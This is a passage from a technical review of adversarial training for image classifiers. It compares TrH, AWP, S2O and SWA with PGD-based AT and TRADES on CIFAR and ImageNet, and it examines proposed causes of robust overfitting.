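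A simpler alternative to a PAC-Bayesian certificate is to hold the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images out of training. Hoeffding's inequality would then bound the test error, with 95% confidence, by the certified error on those images plus one percentage point. The PAC-Bayesian approach uses the same images to improve the posterior, but it gives a better guarantee only if this lowers the certified error by more than the divergence term adds to the bound.

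## How the penalties compare with PGD training and TRADES

TrH, AWP and S2O have to be judged as training methods by their measured accuracy, because none of their derivations gives a useful guarantee for a trained network. Wang and colleagues, who developed TrH, made the broadest comparison of the three. They found large gains for TrH on ImageNet and mostly small differences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

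### What the trial compared

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with AT and with TRADES, in each case alone and with TrH, AWP, S2O or stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA adds no penalty. It keeps a running average of the weights,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} \leftarrow 0.995\,\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} + 0.005\,\theta,$$

and uses that average at test time in place of the final weights. Weights from 200 steps earlier still count 37% as much as the newest ones. Izmailov and colleagues introduced SWA for ordinary training in 2018, and the trial includes it because of its link to flat regions of the loss.

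All the networks were vision transformers: ViT-L16, the 12-layer ViT-B16, and Hybrid-L16, which passes the image through a convolutional ResNet-50 before a ViT-L16. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than the ImageNet dataset used in the trial. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues added one million images generated by a diffusion model to the 50,000 real ones and used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. For ImageNet they added no images and used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 or an $\ell_2$ radius of 3. The TRADES weight $\lambda_t$ was 6 in all the main runs.

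This trial measured robust accuracy with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, the two versions of PGD with adaptive step sizes, so its "AutoAttack" figures refer to those two.

### ImageNet

These are the results for ViT-L16 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

| Addition | AT, clean | AT, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 44.1% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| SWA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
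| S2O | 75.4% | 46.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| AWP | 74.5% | 44.0% | 68.5% | 43.2% |
| TrH | 75.8% | 48.8% | 70.1% | 48.9% |

With AT, TrH raises robust accuracy by 4.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.4. With TRADES, TrH raises robust accuracy by 8.0 points but lowers clean accuracy by 7.7.

Part of the TRADES gain may therefore be a shift along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Plain TRADES has 2.4 points higher clean accuracy than plain AT and 3.2 points lower robust accuracy, which is odd because Wang and colleagues say that $\lambda_t=6$ strongly favours robustness. Every addition to plain TRADES shifts the balance towards robustness, even SWA, which doesn't change training itself.

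Another run, with TrH and $\lambda_t=1$, helps to separate the two effects. It reached 78.7% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy, beating plain TRADES at $\lambda_t=6$ by 0.9 and 5.8 points. Under $\ell_2$ attacks the same change gave 77.1% and 45.2%, against 77.1% and 41.5% for plain TRADES. So TrH does more than trade one accuracy for the other. Wang and colleagues report no plain TRADES run at $\lambda_t=1$, which would be the direct comparison.

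TrH had the highest robust accuracy in every ImageNet comparison, though sometimes only narrowly. For ViT-L16 with AT under $\ell_2$ attacks, TrH reached 47.0% and S2O 46.4%. S2O had better clean accuracy in that comparison, 76.3% against 74.2%.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The differences in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR are much smaller:

| Method | ViT-L16, CIFAR-10 | Hybrid-L16, CIFAR-10 | ViT-L16, CIFAR-100 | Hybrid-L16, CIFAR-100 |
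|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 60.8% | 61.7% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| AT+SWA | 61.7% | 57.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| AT+S2O | 60.2% | 61.6% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| AT+AWP | 62.4% | 61.5% | 32.6% | 32.5% |
| AT+TrH | 61.7% | 61.0% | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| TRADES | 60.3% | 60.8% | 31.4% | 30.6% |
| TRADES+SWA | 60.7% | 59.4% | 32.0% | 29.9% |
| TRADES+S2O | 61.6% | 61.5% | 31.6% | 31.9% |
| TRADES+AWP | 60.8% | 59.8% | 32.2% | 32.1% |
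| TRADES+TrH | 61.4% | 61.7% | 32.1% | 34.1% |

Among methods trained with the same loss, TrH and AWP each lead in three columns and S2O leads in one. Plain AT leads in the remaining case, AT with Hybrid-L16 on CIFAR-10. TrH's clearest result is in the last row, where it reaches 34.1%, 3.5 points above plain TRADES and 2.0 above AWP. Clean accuracy also rose there, from 61.3% to 66.4%.

Wang and colleagues also report ViT-B16 on CIFAR and Hybrid-L16 on ImageNet. Including those runs gives six comparisons for each loss on CIFAR and six on ImageNet. The average changes in AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points relative to AT or TRADES alone, are:

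| Addition | CIFAR, AT | CIFAR, TRADES | ImageNet, AT | ImageNet, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| S2O | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| AWP | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| TrH | +1.0 | +1.5 | +4.2 | +5.6 |

On CIFAR, TrH improved on plain training in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The average gain is small, but that consistency is better evidence than any single comparison. On ImageNet, TrH raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.8 points with AT and lowered it by an average of 4.9 points with TRADES. AWP with TRADES did far worse, losing 8.6 points of clean accuracy while gaining 0.8 points of robustness.

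Wang and colleagues argue from the contrast between the datasets that research should move beyond CIFAR. But the contrast may also arise because a million generated images had already removed much of the overfitting on CIFAR, leaving less for a penalty to reduce. They report no CIFAR runs without generated images, so we can't tell whether the contrast comes from the datasets themselves or from the generated images.

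### Sampling error and variation between runs

Wang and colleagues judge whether differences in accuracy are real with the largest possible standard error, $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/m}$, where $m$ is here the number of test images. This is 0.5 points on CIFAR and 0.2 on ImageNet. They treat two methods as roughly equal if their accuracies, plus or minus one standard error, overlap. A difference must therefore exceed 1.0 point on CIFAR or 0.4 on ImageNet to count as real, and most of the CIFAR differences don't.

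A one-point threshold on CIFAR is lenient if the two networks' errors are independent, because two equally robust networks would then differ by more than that about 16% of the time. But both networks are tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images, the standard error of their difference is about 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their networks disagree.

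Neither calculation covers variation between training runs, which produce different networks when the random numbers differ. The trial gives only one result per setting. The SWA results suggest that this variation could be large. Averaging does not influence training, yet on CIFAR, AT with SWA ranges from 4.5 points below plain AT to 3.3 points above it. Either averaging has very uneven effects on these networks, or separate runs can differ by several points.

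For ViT-B16 on ImageNet, robust accuracy with S2O matches that of plain training to the last printed digit under both losses and both norms, while clean accuracy differs by up to 2.0 points. Four exact matches are unlikely to be chance and may be the result of a copying error.

### Tuning

Each method received a different amount of tuning. Wang and colleagues first chose shared settings, such as the learning rate and data augmentation, with a grid search for each dataset that looked for the best result with plain TRADES. If anything, this favours plain TRADES. They then tuned the additions separately:

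- TrH had seven penalty weights and three schedules to choose from, or up to 21 combinations.
- AWP had five sizes of weight perturbation.
- S2O and SWA each had one setting, taken from earlier work.

They report the best result for each method and describe no separate validation set for choosing it. Picking the best result raises the reported score even when all the settings are equally good. If random variation between settings has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 21 will on average be 0.9 points above a typical one, and the best of five 0.6 points above. That could account for most of the average TrH and AWP gains on CIFAR, but not for gains of four to six points on ImageNet unless runs vary far more than this.

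On CIFAR, TrH adds a weight penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 that the shared settings lack, so the results measure the combined effect of the weight and trace penalties. The grid search for plain TRADES also tried 0.001 but selected zero. On ImageNet, every method has a weight penalty of 0.0001, so the comparison better isolates the effect of the trace penalty.

The AWP runs on ImageNet may be poorly tuned. For ViT-B16 and ViT-L16, the best perturbation size in all eight cases was 0.0001, the smallest value tried, so a smaller one might have worked better.

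The S2O version of TRADES multiplies the clean cross-entropy by 0.7 and keeps the weight of the divergence term at 6. This raises the divergence's weight relative to the cross-entropy from 6 to 8.6, and some of the robustness that S2O adds to TRADES could come from that change alone.

### Attacks and pretraining

Wang and colleagues left out two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, and adding them could only lower the reported accuracies. TrH rewards confident predictions, but one of the attacks they ran is insensitive to the scale of the class scores, which offers some protection against overstated robustness. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would still have been a valuable check on the large ImageNet gains.

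All the networks in the trial were pretrained on a large image collection, so the results may not extend to networks trained from scratch. Theorem 3 also suits pretraining poorly, because its penalty pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

### Memory and speed

TrH costs very little. Wang and colleagues measured memory and speed for ViT-L16 on CIFAR-10, with a batch of 32 images split between two NVIDIA RTX chips:

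| Method | Peak memory per chip | Images per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 5.0 GB | 5.5 |
| AT+TrH | 5.0 GB | 5.2 |
| AT+SWA | 5.6 GB | 4.4 |
| AT+S2O | 8.0 GB | 5.2 |
| AT+AWP | 6.8 GB | 3.7 |

TrH increases the time per image by 6%. S2O is as fast as TrH but needs 60% more memory than plain AT. In the main experiments, plain training and TrH used four Google TPU chips, while AWP, S2O and SWA needed eight because of their memory use.

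The speeds are less certain than the memory figures. At these rates, SWA adds about 0.7 seconds to each training step, far longer than it should take to average 300 million numbers once on such a chip. To measure memory, Wang and colleagues had switched their software to a slow mode that requests memory as needed. This probably slowed the methods that handle extra copies of the weights more than the others.

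Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately measured AWP's training time on convolutional networks in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. An epoch with AWP took 19% longer than one with TRADES on WideResNet-28-10 and 42% longer on ResNet-18. Both figures lie between the 8% overhead that Wu and colleagues claimed and the 49% implied by the table.

### Did the gap shrink?

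Wang and colleagues claim better robust generalisation in their title but report robust accuracy only on test images, so the published results don't show whether TrH narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. Suppose plain AT has 60% robust accuracy on the ImageNet training images. Its test accuracy is 44.1%, so the gap would be 15.9 points. TrH has a higher test accuracy of 48.8%, but if its training accuracy were 66%, the gap would grow to 17.2 points. If its training accuracy were 58%, the gap would shrink to 9.2 points.

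Training-set results for AT and TRADES under one protocol come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark that covers both worst-case and random perturbations. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they report test accuracy under 20-step PGD and the gap, and the sum of the two is the training accuracy:

| Method | Clean | PGD, training | PGD, test | Gap (points) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
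| AT | 83.8% | 74.5% | 49.5% | 25.0 | 46.3% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 69.3% | 53.2% | 16.1 | 49.0% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 62.5% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 48.4% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 63.0% | 48.4% | 14.6 | 44.8% |

Replacing AT with TRADES narrows the gap between robust training and test accuracy by 8.9 points, of which 3.7 come from higher test accuracy and 5.2 from lower training accuracy. KL-PGD finds its perturbations with the TRADES divergence but trains on cross-entropy, as AT does. Its gap is 10.5 points smaller than AT's, but only because it fits the attacked training images less well, and it is less robust than AT on test images.

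A curvature penalty could have the same effect. Xu and Zhang found that AWP limits the growth of curvature during training, but that the robust training loss also falls less than it does without AWP. They argue that penalising sharpness hampers the gradient alignment that lets the network fit attacked images.

### Runs by other groups

Luo and colleagues trained AWP and seven other methods on WideResNet-28-10 and reported gaps under 10-step PGD. The comparison includes MART but omits plain AT and TRADES, so it shows how AWP ranks among improved methods but not how much it adds to the usual baselines.

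| Dataset and method | PGD, training | PGD, test | Gap (points) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MART | 65.8% | 56.3% | 9.5 | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 64.7% | 57.8% | 6.9 | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 42.0% | 32.1% | 10.0 | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 41.9% | 34.0% | 7.9 | 28.9% |
| ImageNet, MART | 57.3% | 43.6% | 13.8 | 38.9% |
| ImageNet, AWP | 58.0% | 45.1% | 12.8 | 40.0% |

AWP has the smaller gap between training and test accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gap is smaller almost entirely because test accuracy is higher, as one would hope from a penalty on overfitting. On CIFAR-10, lower training accuracy accounts for 1.1 points of the 2.6-point reduction.

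Luo and colleagues also propose HICAT, which reduces a network's reliance on misleading image backgrounds. It outperforms AWP on all three datasets, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 54.6% and a gap of 2.9 points on CIFAR-10.

In a separate comparison on WideResNet-34-10, some of their figures may have been copied from Wu and colleagues' 2020 paper rather than produced by new runs. The clean accuracies for MART (84.17%) and AWP (85.57%) are identical to those in that paper, as is the AutoAttack accuracy for MART.

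Luo and colleagues report ImageNet results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the architecture Wang and colleagues used in their earlier trial. AWP reached 46.2% accuracy under AutoAttack in Luo and colleagues' experiments, compared with 39.5% for AT with AWP and 42.2% for AT with TrH in the earlier trial. Luo and colleagues label the attack radius 8/255, although their other ImageNet results use 4/255. The label may be a mistake, but the comparison holds either way because accuracy at 4/255 cannot be lower than at 8/255. The difference in training recipe seems to have mattered more than the choice between AWP and TrH, and the TrH gain might be smaller under the better recipe.

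Neither Luo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues in *PRBench* included TrH or S2O in their comparisons, so the evidence for TrH still comes mainly from the group that proposed it.

### What leads the benchmarks now

Wang and colleagues reported the 48.9% on ImageNet as a record in 2022. HICAT has since reached 50.2% with ViT-B/16, a smaller network than the ViT-L16 behind the old record.

The transformers in the trial trailed other models on CIFAR-10 even then. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page on a benchmark-results site, lists three RobustBench models with robust accuracies of 71.1% (Peng and colleagues, 2023), 70.7% (a different Wang and colleagues, 2023) and 66.1% (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The highest CIFAR-10 result in the trial, 62.4% for AT with AWP, is below all three. The list is too short to establish which model leads today.

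All three are WideResNet-70-16 models, much larger than the networks in most studies of penalties. Luo and colleagues varied network size and the number of generated training images separately, using HICAT on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs:

| Generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| 50,000 | 58.1% | 60.8% |
| 100,000 | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| 200,000 | 61.3% | 62.2% |

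Going from 5,000 to 200,000 generated images adds 5.9 points for the smaller network and 4.3 for the larger one. At a fixed number of images, the larger network adds between 0.9 and 2.7 points, so in these runs the amount of data mattered more than network size. Luo and colleagues say they nearly match Gowal and colleagues, who used 100 million generated images, but they report 62.2% for the larger Gowal model, while CodeSOTA lists 66.1%. If the higher figure is right, HICAT is still about four points behind.

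None of the top three entries on CodeSOTA comes from the papers on TrH, AWP or S2O, though a model could combine such a penalty with other methods. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has an older, undated copy of the RobustBench table that ranks the combination of RST and AWP 29th with 60.04%. RST alone ranks 32nd. A much smaller PreAct ResNet-18, which Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million generated images, ranks 33rd with 58.50%, roughly ten points above the ResNet-18 results for AT and TRADES in *PRBench*.

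## Robust overfitting and its proposed causes

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, extra training images raised robust accuracy more than a larger network did, which suggests that networks trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images overfit. Rice and colleagues documented the clearest symptom in 2020, a fall in test robustness late in training. Xu and Zhang link overfitting to the curvature of the loss, but most other proposed causes do not involve curvature.

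### The late fall in test robustness

Rice and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with AT for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD with $\varepsilon=8/255$ for both training and testing. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

Robust test error fell sharply to 43.2% just after the first learning-rate drop, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. Robust training error kept falling throughout, and clean test error fell slightly after the most robust checkpoint, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so neither measure revealed the overfitting.

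Robust overfitting occurred on all four datasets and under both norms. "Best" is the lowest robust test error at any checkpoint, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. The last column gives the change in clean test error between the same two points.

| Dataset and norm | Best | Final | Rise (points) | Change in clean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | −0.2 |
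| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | +13.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | +23.1 |

The ImageNet results are the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training two published models instead of starting from scratch. Clean error rose by 13.5 and 23.1 points, so the networks deteriorated in general, not only under attack. The final $\ell_\infty$ error also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that robustness can decline without a general deterioration.

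Robust overfitting doesn't require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lower the rate gradually. The robust test error curves were smoother but still turned upward, and the best checkpoint was worse in every case than with a sudden drop. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust test error began to rise before any drop.

Training and testing used the same attack, so the overfitting was not just a result of the networks learning to resist one attack. Rice and colleagues also trained networks with the one-step FGSM attack. With a step of 10/255, training eventually led to "catastrophic overfitting" to that weak attack. A step of 7/255 avoided this, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

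### Early stopping and the other remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the most robust checkpoint. Choosing it on the test images would leak information, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. With a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the test images.

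They then trained the same network to the end with other standard remedies, each at its best setting:

| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ weight penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| $\ell_2$ weight penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
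| 500,000 extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and only at the best checkpoint. The $\ell_2$ weight penalty, one of the two penalties in the trace objective of Wang and colleagues, did not prevent robust overfitting on its own unless it was so strong that the network also fitted the training images poorly.

Early stopping also explains most of the gain originally attributed to the TRADES loss. The published TRADES code stops one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, so its result already included early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. With the same network and attack as the original TRADES evaluation, early-stopped AT had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly below the 43.4% published for TRADES.

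Wider networks were more robust at both the best and the final checkpoint, but the gap between the two checkpoints persisted at every width. So adding parameters and adding epochs have different effects, although both let a network fit the training set more closely.

### Sample needs and extra data

In the Gaussian model that Schmidt and colleagues analysed in 2018, robust learning needs about seven times as many examples as ordinary learning for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring constants. This result could explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images, but not why test robustness peaks and then falls during training, because the result applies however long the learner trains.

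The 500,000 extra images in the table came from the TinyImages collection, and an ordinary classifier supplied their labels. Adding these images lowered the best robust error by 6.5 points compared with early stopping. The final error was 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs. Rice and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the best and final error to these fluctuations rather than to severe overfitting, since the learning curve shows no steady decline in performance.

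Gains elsewhere are similar in size. RST scores about six points higher than TRADES in the AutoAttack results that Wu and colleagues collected, and Luo and colleagues gained up to 5.9 points with generated images.

A larger training set is also harder to fit, so the gap between training and test accuracy probably shrinks by more than test accuracy rises. For example, if extra images lowered training accuracy from 90% to 75% and raised test accuracy from 50% to 57%, the gap would shrink by 22 points, from 40 to 18, but only 7 of those points would come from greater robustness on new images.

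In the PAC-Bayesian bound, extra data increases $m$. With a divergence of 5,000 and the best $\beta$, going from 50,000 to 550,000 examples would cut the penalty from 0.224 to 0.067. This overstates the reduction, because the divergence may grow when the weights have more data to fit, and because the theorem requires independent examples from the test distribution. TinyImages photographs with machine-made labels don't meet that condition, and neither do images from a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs. These images can still improve the network, but they don't count towards $m$ in its guarantee.

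### Hard and mislabelled images

Another proposed cause is the presence of particular training images. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked images by difficulty, measured as average adversarial loss over all epochs. They then trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, choosing the easiest, the hardest or a random selection from each class.

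With AT at $\varepsilon=8/255$, robust test error showed the usual late rise when training on the random selection, but not when training on the easiest images. On the hardest images, training failed and overfitting was more severe. A network trained on the hardest images without any attack still reached a reasonable clean test accuracy, so these images can be useful for training.

Liu and colleagues also followed groups of images during AT on the full dataset. The loss fell first on the easy images. Late in training, as robust test error rose, it fell fastest on the hard ones. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because difficulty is defined by average loss. An image whose loss falls only late has a high average, so the definition almost guarantees the pattern. The experiment with selected images is more convincing, though the easiest images in a class look much alike, so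 the selections differ in variety as well as difficulty.

Liu and colleagues added images to the training set in order of difficulty and found that the harder ones improved robustness only with early stopping. Hard images therefore seem to help until the network fits them too closely.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested the idea more directly. They trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. Using each network's most robust checkpoint, they listed the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of a given architecture got wrong. There were 8,979 such "robustly unlearnable" images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10.

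They then built training sets for ResNet-18 from images that every network got right, and replaced up to 20% of these with unlearnable ones. In the full dataset, about 10% of images are unlearnable for ResNet-18. As the unlearnable share of the training set rose, test robustness under AT fell and the gap widened. Because the experiment changes this share directly, it is better evidence of cause than a correlation during training.

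Lee and Chung's theoretical model suggests how a few training images could greatly reduce robustness on new images. Each example consists of patches. One patch contains a useful feature, either $u$, which the network can represent, or $v$, which it cannot. The other patches contain random noise. The network soon learns $u$, and the examples with $u$ then have little further effect on the weights. The examples with $v$ still have a high loss, and the network can lower it only by memorising the noise in their other patches. An attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new images. They prove that robust test error on examples with $u$ tends to zero if all training examples contain $u$, but stays near one half or higher if just a few contain $v$.

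In this model, the attacker may change only the signal patch during training but every patch at test time, so the network never trains against the perturbation that defeats it. Lee and Chung present the restriction on the training attack as an idealisation that makes the failure more telling. But it is also an important limitation, because it makes the model less like the experiments of Rice and colleagues, whose networks failed against the same attack they had trained on.

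Some hard images may simply have the wrong label. Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and mislabelled images among the hardest ones. *Does Order Matter* gives a lower limit on the gap that label noise causes, for squared loss and labels between $-1$ and 1:

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\varepsilon\Big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the error that label noise makes unavoidable for any predictor, $\hat R_0$ is the clean training loss, and $L$ is the most the output can change per unit change in the input. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0396. A network with a clean training loss of 0.01 and $L\varepsilon=0.05$ must then have a gap of at least 0.017.

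With no attack, the same formula gives a guaranteed gap of 0.030. The guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack grows, because the proof replaces the robust test loss with the smaller clean test loss. The result therefore shows that fitting noisy labels creates a gap, but it cannot explain why AT overfits more than ordinary training. In 2022, Dong, Liu and Shang proposed a cause specific to attacks. AT gives a perturbed image the same label as the clean one, even if the perturbation has made that label less appropriate, so it can create label noise where the original labels were correct.

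Lee and Chung argue that their unlearnable images are not corrupted data, because larger networks learn most of them. WideResNet-34-10 has roughly 3,700 fewer unlearnable images than ResNet-18, and the argument is reasonable for those images. It is weaker for the 1,559 that remain unlearnable, some of which could well be mislabelled.

### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that a network in AT first learns features shared between classes and later stops using them. Wheels, for example, help a network distinguish cars and trucks from birds and frogs, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. On this account, once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features unique to one class, which avoid this extra score. Robustness on new images then falls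 because the shared features were useful there.

To measure this, they multiply each last-layer feature by its weight for the correct class and average the results over attacked test images of that class, which gives one list of feature contributions per class. They then compute the cosine similarity between each class's list and every other class's list, and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the total can be at most 90.

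For a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$, the score fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Wei and colleagues found the same decline on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, under $\ell_2$ attacks and in a small vision transformer. At $\varepsilon=2/255$, where robust overfitting is much milder, the best and last checkpoints did not differ significantly.

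However, the score does not track robustness closely. At the tenth epoch it was 16.7, almost twice its final value, although robust accuracy was only 36.9%. It also fell to 2.1 when a network trained with a one-step attack underwent catastrophic overfitting. A low score therefore accompanies two different failures and may result from both.

Wei and colleagues support the hypothesis with a linear model of three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each other class. Above a certain $\varepsilon$, minimising the robust loss sets the weight of the shared features to zero, although a positive weight would make correct answers under attack more likely. But the loss in this theorem is an average over the whole data distribution, so the model would drop the shared features even with unlimited data, and training and test accuracy would suffer equally. The theorem therefore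 describes a conflict between the loss and accuracy rather than overfitting. Wei and colleagues account for the rise in training accuracy by adding that the network also memorises its training images.

### Stability and very wide networks

Stability analysis is the study of how much the trained weights would change if one training example were replaced. If they change little, the network cannot depend heavily on any one example, so its training and test losses must be close.

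If two runs of gradient descent have training sets that differ in a single example, an update on an example they share never moves their weights further apart, provided the loss is smooth and convex, the steps are small enough and there is no attack. Under attack, such an update can move the weights apart, because the worst perturbation for each run depends on that run's weights, and the two perturbations may differ even when the weights are nearly the same. Each update can then increase the distance between the weights by an amount proportional to the step size and to $\varepsilon$.

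Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, turn this into a bound for convex losses. They study several computers that train together. With a single computer, the bound is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R-\hat R]\big| \;\le\; 2L_w\left(L_{wx}\,\varepsilon+\frac{L_w}{m}\right)\sum_{n=1}^{T}\mu_n,$$

where $\mu_n$ is the step size of update $n$, $L_w$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_{wx}$ limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The bound grows with the attack radius and with the length of training. The measured gap did the same in their logistic-regression experiments, which used 100 training examples with 200 features each.

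The bound poorly matches the timing of robust overfitting in a real training run. In the schedule that Rice and colleagues used, the learning rate drops tenfold after the first 100 epochs, so those epochs contribute 95% of the sum of step sizes. The bound is therefore almost at its final value before robust overfitting begins. It can still be correct as an upper bound, but it doesn't explain why robust overfitting begins when it does.

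The convex bound extends earlier work by Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) on training with a single computer. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues restate that work without assuming convexity, for a step size that shrinks over time. The term they blame for robust overfitting stays positive even when the attack radius is zero, so their bound does not isolate the effect of the attack. Their experiments are more informative about that effect. AT had larger generalisation errors than training on random perturbations, which suggests that searching for the worst perturbation matters, beyond simply altering the images.

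Tian and Mao (2025) use a stability argument to attribute robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD, which can turn a tiny change in the gradient into a full step in the opposite direction. Robust test error on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose less under $\ell_2$ attacks, which don't use signs. This is compatible with their account, but the $\ell_2$ attacks on those datasets were also weaker, as the much lower error rates show, and on ImageNet the rise was larger under $\ell_2$.

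Fu and Wang analyse networks so wide that each weight barely moves during training, which makes the network almost linear in its weights. In their theory, very long adversarial training with squared loss produces the same network as training without attacks, and so destroys robustness. Real networks stay far from that limit. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classified 49% of attacked test images correctly after 200 epochs, whereas ordinary training gives almost no robustness. Lee and Chung also cite earlier work that found the near-linear regime insufficient to explain robustness.

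### Where the explanations disagree

The proposed explanations predict different effects from extra training data. If a shortage of examples causes overfitting, more data should help. In the stability bound, only the term $L_w/m$ shrinks with more data. With both constants equal to 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, ten times as many images would lower the bracket only from 0.03139 to 0.03137. The linear model of shared features already assumes unlimited data, so more images would not change its prediction. In the learning curve with 500,000 extra images, test accuracy rose and the steady late decline disappeared, which favours the shortage explanation.

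The effect of the attack radius is less clear. The stability bound grows with $\varepsilon$, and Liu and colleagues report more severe overfitting at larger radii. Wei and colleagues cite findings that the trend reverses above 8/255. They explain that at such radii a network learns fewer shared features in the first place and so has fewer to lose. Their own results are:

| Radius | Best robust accuracy | Last | Fall (points) | Fall as share of best |
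|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

The fall shrinks in percentage points but hardly changes as a share of the best accuracy. The apparent reversal may just reflect that less robust networks have less robustness to lose. If so, these figures don't show which explanation is right.

Soft labels have produced the largest effects. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher on attacked images, instead of a label that gives one class probability 1. Lee and Chung trained students with five distillation methods and two teachers. One teacher was almost certain of its answers on the unlearnable images and the other was very unsure, as measured by entropy, which is zero for complete certainty and 2.30 for an even guess among ten classes.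 The averages over the five methods were:

| | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's final accuracy, PGD | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Student's final accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Late fall in robust test accuracy (points) | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Robust generalisation gap (points) | 53.2 | 28.1 |

The confident teacher was the highly robust WideResNet-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues. Across a wider range of teachers, more robust ones also tended to produce less robust students.

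The unsure teacher removed almost all of the late drop in test accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 25 points, to 28. About half of that reduction came from higher test accuracy and half from students fitting the training images less closely. Whatever causes robust overfitting therefore explains only part of the gap, and a shortage of training examples remains a plausible cause of the rest.

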